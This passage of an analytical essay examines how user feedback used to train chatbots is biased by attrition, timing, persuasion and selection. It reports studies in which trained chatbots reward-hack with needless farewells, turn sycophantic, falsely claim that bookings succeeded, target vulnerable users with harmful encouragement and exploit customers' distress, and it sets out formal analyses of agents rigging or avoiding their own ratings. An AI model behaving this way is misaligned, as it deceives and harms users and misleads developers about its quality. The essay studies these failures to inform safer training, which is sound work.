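Losses below the threshold η are ignored, and a loss twice as far above it counts four times as much. The developer sets the threshold by assuming a minimum size for the smallest group. In the example of programmers and students, if each user's loss is their rate of dissatisfaction and η is 0.2, the programmers' loss of 0.10 is ignored. The update that raised students' loss from 0.40 to 0.43 would raise the total from 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 to 0.2 × 0.0529 = 0.0106, so the update would be rejected.

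The team tried the method on a keyboard that suggests the next word. They trained ten versions, one with standard training and one with the new method for each of five mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid workers then each retyped ten tweets from one of the dialects. The new method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the keyboard from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell slightly. If the number of new users per round stays constant, a group's eventual size is that number divided by the share of users who leave each round. Cutting that share from 30% to 15% would therefore double the minority group's eventual size.

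The experiment shows that the method can improve service for a minority, but it does not show how real users leave, because the researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, measured retention with a yes-or-no question, and simulated later rounds from the answers. The method also needs data from the people it protects. If a group has left completely, there is no loss to measure, and if a few members remain, they may not rate. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can create high losses that resemble those of a minority, so a few users who reject every answer could gain a great deal of influence.

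Fairness rules don't necessarily solve the problem. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same equation to study decisions about two known groups. It assumes that when a group's share grows, decisions become more favourable to it and it keeps more of its users. If the system also starts nearly empty, any difference in retention makes one group's share grow every round, and the other group may eventually vanish.

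Zhang and colleagues found that this can happen even under common fairness rules, if a rule equalises something other than what makes people stay. For instance, approving two groups of loan applicants at equal rates won't stop one group from shrinking if its members leave because of wrong decisions. Similarly, an agent that refuses programmers and students equally often will still lose students if they leave because its answers are wrong.

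Later research has treated this as part of a wider problem. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied models that change the data on which developers retrain them, and proved that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that worst-group training needs strong regularisation to help the worst-off group on new data, because a large neural network can otherwise fit every group's training data almost perfectly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which learns several reward models for raters with different preferences and trains for the least satisfied group.

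Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergent Specialization from Participation Dynamics and Multi-Learner Retraining* that when users can move between several services, each service tends to specialise in some of them, and the overall outcome can be better than with a single service. Dissatisfied students who leave one chatbot may find another that suits them, but the first chatbot's satisfaction score would still rise without any improvement in its answers, because they no longer rate it.

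### How much bias does attrition cause?

These models assume that dissatisfied users leave more often, but the evidence for this from chatbots is weak. Nam and colleagues compared developers' average mood over four weeks with whether they used Google's assistant in the next four. The correlation between better mood and returning was 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, which excludes anyone who gave up immediately and may understate the link.

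The bias also depends on whether the same users stay dissatisfied. If 1,000 identical users each have a 75% chance of a good experience in every round, and everyone who has a bad one leaves, the chatbot loses about 250 users in the first round. Those who remain still have a 75% chance of being satisfied in the next. The chatbot loses as many users as in the first round of the earlier example, but this causes no bias because the users who left were unlucky and were no harder to satisfy than those who stayed.

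Panel surveys, which interview the same people for years, show that this can matter in practice. In *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (1998), Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt examined the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that began in 1968. By 1989 the survey had lost about half of its original members. Those who left tended to be poorer and to have less stable earnings and marriages, but the sample remained roughly representative. These characteristics explained very little of who left, and some of the differences faded over time.

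Heavy attrition is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot's ratings are biased. But the comparison with the survey is limited, because income is only loosely connected with the decision to leave a survey, while dissatisfaction with a chatbot is a direct reason to stop using it. The survey also did not change in response to the people who stayed. When a developer keeps retraining a chatbot, even a small difference in who leaves can affect the next version, which can then affect who leaves next.

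### Reviewers who drop out

Customers can also stop being potential raters while remaining customers. Online reviews contain many very high and very low scores and few in between. The usual explanation is that people get more out of sharing a strong opinion than a moderate one. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, proposed that people with moderate experiences lose interest or forget sooner.

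In their model, a customer posts a review in each period with probability r. A customer who doesn't post drops out for good with probability φ. From N customers, the expected number of reviews is

N × r / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − r))

Suppose 1,000 customers have extreme experiences and 1,000 have moderate ones, and each customer has a 5% chance of posting a review in any period. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second drop out each period, the groups will write about 345 and 149 reviews. Extreme experiences then make up 70% of reviews but only half of all experiences, even though active customers in both groups are equally likely to post.

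Brandes and colleagues tested the idea with a European travel website in *Extremity bias in online reviews* (*Journal of Marketing Research*, 2022). The website sent customers a reminder to review their hotel one, two, five or nine days after their trip. The researchers compared customers who had received the reminder with customers who had not, at the same number of days after travel. In their model, a reminder should reduce the proportion of extreme reviews if customers with moderate opinions have been dropping out, and raise it if customers with extreme opinions have more reason to post or are more numerous. Reminders led to 10% fewer extreme reviews.

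The result is evidence that the other explanations are incomplete, but they may still contribute. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that the concentration at the extremes varied with how selective customers were about what they reviewed. Either mechanism would leave a chatbot with few ratings of merely adequate answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* describes chatbot raters as mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied.

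### Keeping users at goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, try to stop users from leaving a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets. In some of the datasets, they did so in more than half of the longest conversations.

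The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with popular companion apps and then said goodbye. Of the replies to 1,200 farewells, 37% used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment.

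This is good evidence that the tactics exist and work in the short term. It doesn't show that the apps learned them from user feedback, since a company could also write them into a character's instructions. But training could reinforce them if the reward depended on whether a user kept talking. Meta, for example, measures whether a user continues the conversation, so an angry reply to a guilt-inducing message counts the same as a friendly one.

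In the final experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A reward based on the current conversation would miss any departures, because they happen later. If the people who most dislike the tactic do leave, the remaining users will object to it less, and a later test on them will make it look more acceptable than it was when the app introduced it.

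## When the rating is given

A user who likes a chatbot's advice in the morning may think less of it by evening, after trying it. The rating therefore depends on when the user gives it, and an agent can influence the timing.

Suppose a coding agent works through three steps with each user, and each step has a 60% chance of pleasing the user, independently of the others. If the agent asks for a rating after a step that the developer picked in advance, 60% of its ratings are good. If it asks after the first step that pleases the user, or after the last step if none does, 93.6% are good (1 − 0.4³). Each user gets one request in both cases. If every user answers it honestly, the response rate is 100% either way, so checking for nonresponse would not reveal the difference.

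In symbols, let Y_t be the rating a user would give at moment t, T the moment when the user gives it, and τ the moment the developer cares about. The bias from timing is

E[Y_T] − E[Y_τ]

An agent can widen this gap by creating more moments when people tend to react well, or by getting rated before the user learns the outcome.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of Love reactions, shows how the timing of a rating can shape training. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a Love reaction, which is a heart. These reactions are rare, and users often give them to end a conversation warmly.

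Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with users returning. When a new user's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

The reward model that predicts hearts was trained on a million examples. The researchers oversampled messages with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the data, and labelled the rest 0. On later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

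The team then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. In training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 for all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
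|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, these increases amount to 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. They assume that prompts are independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

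Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful. Both trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it kept wishing them a good day. The researchers call this reward hacking and trace it to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

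### Did the goodbyes earn the extra hearts?

Meta's evidence shows that the chatbot learned to write a kind of message that often received hearts. These farewells may also have created moments when users were readier to react, but the study doesn't test this, and its figures suggest that the effect was small. If messages containing "bye" kept receiving hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Farewells without the word, such as "take care", would add something. But the more cheerful tone probably explains more of the 28% increase, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

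Even the 2% may be too high. A user often decides to leave first, which leads to both the chatbot's farewell and the heart. Saying "bye" in the middle of a conversation would then imitate a good ending without producing one. The reward model learned only which messages had received hearts, so it could not tell whether a farewell caused the heart or merely came with it. If the farewells did not cause the hearts, the chatbot exploited the reward model and gained little from real users.

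Goodbyes could also raise the score by shortening conversations, because Meta measured hearts per prompt. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and each contains ten prompts. The rate is then 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight prompts instead, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, with the same number of hearts. The study reports that individual responses stayed about the same length, but it gives no figures for prompts per conversation. Counting hearts per user would remove this effect. Meta could test whether farewells themselves prompt hearts by adding them to randomly chosen messages and comparing the reactions.

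### Thumbs on Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern among users of Meta's AI characters. People typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model that predicts thumbs-up can therefore learn to reward flattery. Users also tended to rate the final, concrete answer rather than early clarifying replies, so the model favoured long answers over questions.

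Training on thumbs-up can favour guessing over asking a question first, even when asking leads to more thumbs-up overall. Suppose a chatbot that guesses is right 50% of the time, one that asks first is right 90% of the time, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of right answers and no wrong ones. In 100 conversations, asking gets 1.8 thumbs-up on average and guessing gets 1, but users only rate the final answer. Meta trains on one response at a time and keeps the earlier conversation fixed, so a model that predicts thumbs-up would score the question at 0 and the guess at 1%, and training on those scores would favour the guess.

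By contrast, Meta's prediction of whether a user will continue the conversation favours questions. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. The last answer in a conversation never gets written feedback, because no user message follows it. Developers who train on hearts therefore learn mostly about the ends of conversations, which they can't learn about from replies.

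Nie and colleagues also describe a failed release, version 12 of the character model. The reward model for user traffic scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Under the reward model for internal test conversations, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product, rose by just 0.05%. The team blames overfitting, meaning that training pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. The team now tries to keep these win rates below 65%.

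Version 12 shows that a predicted score can rise sharply while real engagement gets worse. It is not evidence of a timing effect, because the win rates came from models of annotators' preferences and not from users' thumbs ratings. Nie and colleagues cite Version 12's failure, together with the biases in users' reactions, as their reason for using user signals only to help rank candidate responses and not directly in reinforcement learning.

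Ranking candidates reduces the influence of user signals but doesn't remove it. If one candidate in ten contained a farewell and the ranking always preferred it, choosing the best of four would put a farewell in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the training examples. The Love study also used best-of-four selection, over roughly 10,000 steps, and its model still produced unnecessary goodbyes. Meta's characters are probably better protected because most of their reward comes from annotators' preferences.

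### Advice rated before its results

Someone shopping for a television might ask a chatbot whether a particular set has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says yes, the customer is pleased at first and disappointed after delivery. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what a chatbot learns when it gets its rating before delivery.

In their main experiment, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or nothing. The researchers measured the true value of the advice by scoring the result. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1.

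During training, a larger language model played both customer and judge. When it rated the chatbot right after each conversation, the satisfaction ratings it gave rose as training continued, but the true value of the advice fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues propose an alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which simulates the outcome of the purchase and shows it to the judge before asking for a rating. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the chatbot can influence. If the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on the chatbot's answer.

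The team then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots in the shopping task, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

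| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, which is well within chance for groups of this size. A developer who collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although people rated it more than a point higher once they knew the outcome. This is strong evidence that early ratings can miss a large difference in quality. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens with real products, since the purchases were imaginary and each task had a clear requirement. The second ratings would also miss cases where a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing new.

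There is much less evidence from everyday use. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and asks again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation that follows travel advice. Eight people used it for two weeks, and it captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a second rating. When participants changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it. They said this was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options, not simply because time had passed.

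The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak support. Only eight people gave ratings, and because they rated six qualities, one of the six tests could easily reach that level by chance. The second ratings also have a selection problem. The extension asked again only if it detected a related event, so someone who ignored the chatbot's advice may never have had the chance to revise their rating.

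Delaying the rating helps only if users eventually discover what went wrong. Among rated Claude conversations, those that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially distorting users' beliefs or actions had an above-average share of thumbs-up. Where the transcript showed signs that the harm had already happened, the share depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average when users had acted on the AI's script, for example by sending a romantic message it had written, and many of these users said they regretted it. The share was still above average when users had adopted a false belief. Most of them went on believing it, so a later rating would probably have been just as favourable.

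Regretted actions had low ratings partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify them. The method also could not detect regret that a user never mentioned in the same conversation, as when someone sent a message, regretted it and closed the app.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce users' apparent preference for such conversations. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used a standard reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Picking from larger samples did not change the rate of problematic responses much. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest a stronger preference than the reward model's choices do, so a developer that trains directly on those ratings may face a larger problem than one that uses a reward model of this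 kind.

### When companies ask for reviews

Online retailers have tested the effect of timing on a much larger scale. *Ask for Reviews at the Right Time* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised field experiments, which covered more than 300,000 customers according to the researchers' summary, *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* (2023). In the first, a South Korean travel marketplace sent reminders 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after a trip or other booking. In the second, a clothing marketplace used different intervals. For each interval, the researchers compared customers who got a reminder with a random group who didn't.

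Immediate reminders made customers less likely to post a review, while later reminders made them more likely to post one. Jung and colleagues suggest that people resent being asked too soon, but that a later request revives a fading memory. Timing had almost no effect on the ratings, the sentiment or the length of the reviews.

This is good evidence that a change in timing can alter the number of ratings without biasing their average. However, the marketplaces assigned the intervals at random, whereas the coding agent in the three-step example waited until the user was pleased. Travellers had also finished their trip before the first reminder arrived, so they already knew what they were rating, which someone who has just received advice from a chatbot often doesn't. The average may also stay the same when the mix of reviews changes, for example if one-star and five-star reviews both become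 rarer. Brandes and colleagues found that reminders reduced the share of extreme hotel reviews.

### Feedback that tapers

People also judge an agent against what they have come to expect from it, so the same action can get a different reaction later in training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares and scored each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

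The researchers had in fact programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, another saw a slow dog that took a safe but slow route, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe, slow route. People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that route an average score of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the slow dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

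The same step therefore scored 28 points higher after a bad start than it did for the slow dog. An agent trying to maximise praise might gain by behaving badly and then improving, although it would probably lose points while behaving badly. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated human feedback as an ordinary reward often got stuck in cycles of unintended behaviour that kept earning positive feedback.

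Their own algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, with the agent's current behaviour as the baseline:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V is the expected total from following that policy throughout. As the agent learns to choose the best action every time, V approaches Q and the advantage shrinks to zero. A trainer who gives feedback this way will gradually stop praising good behaviour. The algorithm makes no change without feedback, so the agent keeps what it has learned.

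Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainers may have been responding to the agent's improvement or may have become tired. The dog experiment can't show which explanation is right, because participants were asked for a score after every step.

Under either explanation, a developer that counts silence as failure would get misleading scores. Suppose 5% of satisfied users praise a chatbot's new ability when it first appears, but only 1% do once they are used to it. The chatbot's score for that ability would fall by 80% even though the ability works as well as before. A new version that was no better could then score higher because it was unfamiliar.

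## Selecting raters, persuading raters and choosing a goal

A chatbot that starts to flatter its users may win over people who would have complained, or it may only prompt people who already liked it to say so. Suppose 1,000 people use it, 600 would approve of it if asked, and 2% of both those who approve and those who don't leave a rating. The developer can expect 12 good ratings and 8 bad ones, or 60% approval. If flattery wins over 150 of the unhappy users, the developer can expect 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones. If it changes nobody's mind but doubles the response rate of users who approve, the developer can expect 24 good ratings and 8 bad ones. Recorded approval is 75% in both cases.

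### Would the score change if everyone responded?

Making everyone whose views the developer cares about respond would distinguish these cases. Approval would stay at 75% if flattery had changed people's minds, and fall back to 60% if it had changed only who responded. Similarly, an agent would gain nothing by sending its work to a lenient reviewer if every reviewer had to judge it, and Composer would have gained nothing from broken tool calls if someone had scored the unfinished tasks.

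As before, Y is the user's experience, M the mark, and R = 1 if the mark reaches the data. If Δ is the difference between an agent's new behaviour and its old behaviour, then

Δ E[M | R = 1] = Δ E[Y] + Δ(E[M] − E[Y]) + Δ(E[M | R = 1] − E[M])

The terms on the right measure better work, persuasion and selection. The 15 points that flattery adds count as persuasion if it improves users' opinions, and as selection if it only makes satisfied users respond more often.

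An agent may also influence which goal it is given. Suppose it can take instructions from either of two managers, one who wants a one-page summary and one who wants a full audit. If it asks the first manager, it can earn a high, honest rating for easy work. A developer can detect this by scoring the agent on a goal set before it acted.

| What the agent changes | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|
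| Which ratings arrive | Everyone has to respond |
| What raters say | Raters judge from facts that the agent can't distort |
| What its goal is | Someone fixes the goal before the agent acts |

One act can do more than one of these things. Choosing a manager, for instance, selects a respondent as well as a goal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks that several changes each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed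 too much focus on short-term feedback.

These explanations concern what users say when they respond. OpenAI doesn't claim that satisfied users became more likely to click or that unhappy ones stopped rating, so the episode is not evidence of nonresponse bias. Nonresponse bias is still possible, since neither of OpenAI's statements gives response rates. In the example above, 1,000 conversations produce 20 ratings after successful persuasion and 32 after selection. OpenAI could compare the two versions of its model in the same way, though persuasion and selection may have occurred at once.

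Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. A company can log whether each test user returns without waiting for a click, so missing thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can't explain the higher return rate. After the release, the most vocal users hated the new version, but people who complain in public are also self-selected. OpenAI went back to its March version, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, so the reward signal added in April can't be the only cause of the sycophancy.

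Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to getting a rating from everyone. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, who received replies that either endorsed or criticised their side of a personal conflict. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers asked participants in both conditions to rate the replies, and the agreeable replies scored 9% to 15% higher. People who received agreeable replies also became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Agreement can therefore raise a score even when it doesn't affect who gives a rating.

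How much people prefer agreement depends on whom a developer asks, and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in three sets of human comparisons, as the share in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena (a public website where people vote on models' answers), and 1.5 among annotators from five countries.

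When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points among the international annotators. Selection could explain part of this contrast, because Chatbot Arena's voters choose to take part. But the two groups also saw different conversations and instructions.

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models after each stage of training. Models trained on example answers, but not yet on preferences, already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

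Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that before this fine-tuning, models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every later checkpoint did. The two studies disagree about the earliest stage, since the untuned models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. Both give good reason not to blame ratings for all sycophancy, but neither covers GPT-4o, so they don't show that the thumbs data were harmless in that update.

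Timing may also have played a part, since Nie and colleagues link ChatGPT's sycophancy to the same end-of-conversation thumbs-up that they saw at Meta.

### Training on users who reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far persuasion can go when a chatbot trains on users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, other language models played the users and reacted to the chatbot's messages. The researchers marked especially good reactions as thumbs-up and especially bad ones as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this until the reward stopped rising.

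They did this in four environments:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful urges such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.
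- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The simulated users were there to supply feedback, so the chatbot could raise its score without selecting who responded. Making everyone respond would not have removed the incentive to influence their ratings.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy environment so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

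Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough to reward a chatbot for encouraging harm. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. A chatbot that never encourages harm gets 78.8% approval, and one that always does gets 11.6%. A chatbot that encourages harm only with vulnerable users gets 80.2%. Its overall approval is only 1.4 points higher than if it never encouraged harm, so a developer could easily miss the change, but approval rises by 70 points in the conversations where it encourages harm.

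The team's remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for safety. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking environment the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking.

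The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, and none of the experiments involved real users. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products.

Later work supports parts of the result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adapted three of the environments to a method that trains a model on its own current output. It found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the environment's design.

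In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each audience member had to choose between two messages and could not abstain. Harmful or misleading content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often from a low level. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In the two exceptions, the other model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

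*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, by giving each a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models pushed the goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The results show that many newer models will target a disclosed weakness when an instruction gives them a reason, but not that user ratings would teach them to do it, because the goal came from a prompt.

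### A child who asks one parent

In all these experiments, someone other than the agent defines what earns a reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child must choose between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker goal gives a reward of 10 and the doctor goal gives 1.

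The child's power over the goal depends on what the parents would say. Armstrong and colleagues consider three sets of beliefs about this:

| What the child believes | Chance of banker if it asks its mother | Chance of banker if it asks its father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
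| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world that the child can only discover. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but its choice still decides the outcome when the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask.

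To state this formally, let w be the state of the world, h the full history of what the agent does and observes, and G a possible goal, meaning a rule that assigns a reward to every history. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the world:

P(G | h) = Σ P(G | w) × P(w | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions can reveal which world it is in, but they can't change the goal that belongs to that world.

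A process is unriggable if the expected goal is the same under every policy π. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) × Ḡ(h)

must not depend on π, where the sum runs over histories and Ḡ(h) is the average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The same must hold if the agent starts from any point partway through.

The case with four equally likely combinations meets this condition but is not uninfluenceable. In one of the four worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from its mother, it becomes certain of the banker goal, so every world consistent with her answer must have that goal, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father's answer, this world must also have the doctor goal, but a single world can't make both goals certain.

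Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goals, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The matching goals can be strange. With four possible combinations of the parents' answers, the world where both parents say banker gets a goal of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, while a world where they disagree gets 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor. A child that hears "banker" from its mother could be in either world, and the average of those two goals is the banker goal.

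### Manipulation without changing the expected goal

An unriggable process can still reward manipulation, as a chess example in the paper shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. There is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it should always swap. Everyone can see the coin, so requiring more responses would not help.

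Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. If asking the mother costs 1 point and the parents disagree as in the table, the child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking its father. But asking her is worse by 1 point whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can cause a guaranteed loss like this after some relabelling of its goals, and that an unriggable process never does.

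The researchers also tested the idea in a small simulated grid. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money worth 10 under the banker goal lies to the north, and a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor goal lies to the south. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. If the agent asks neither parent, it treats the two goals as equally likely. They defined the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with one that used their remedy.

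| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score it gives itself | Score on the mother's goal | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
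| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent does best by its own measure if it never asks, because the rule for unasked questions gives it half credit for the money and an answer would take that credit away. Similarly, a coding agent might avoid being rated when it expects a bad rating, if the developer scores a missing rating higher than a bad one. Requiring the parents to answer would remove the gain from not asking.

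### Learning from what would have happened

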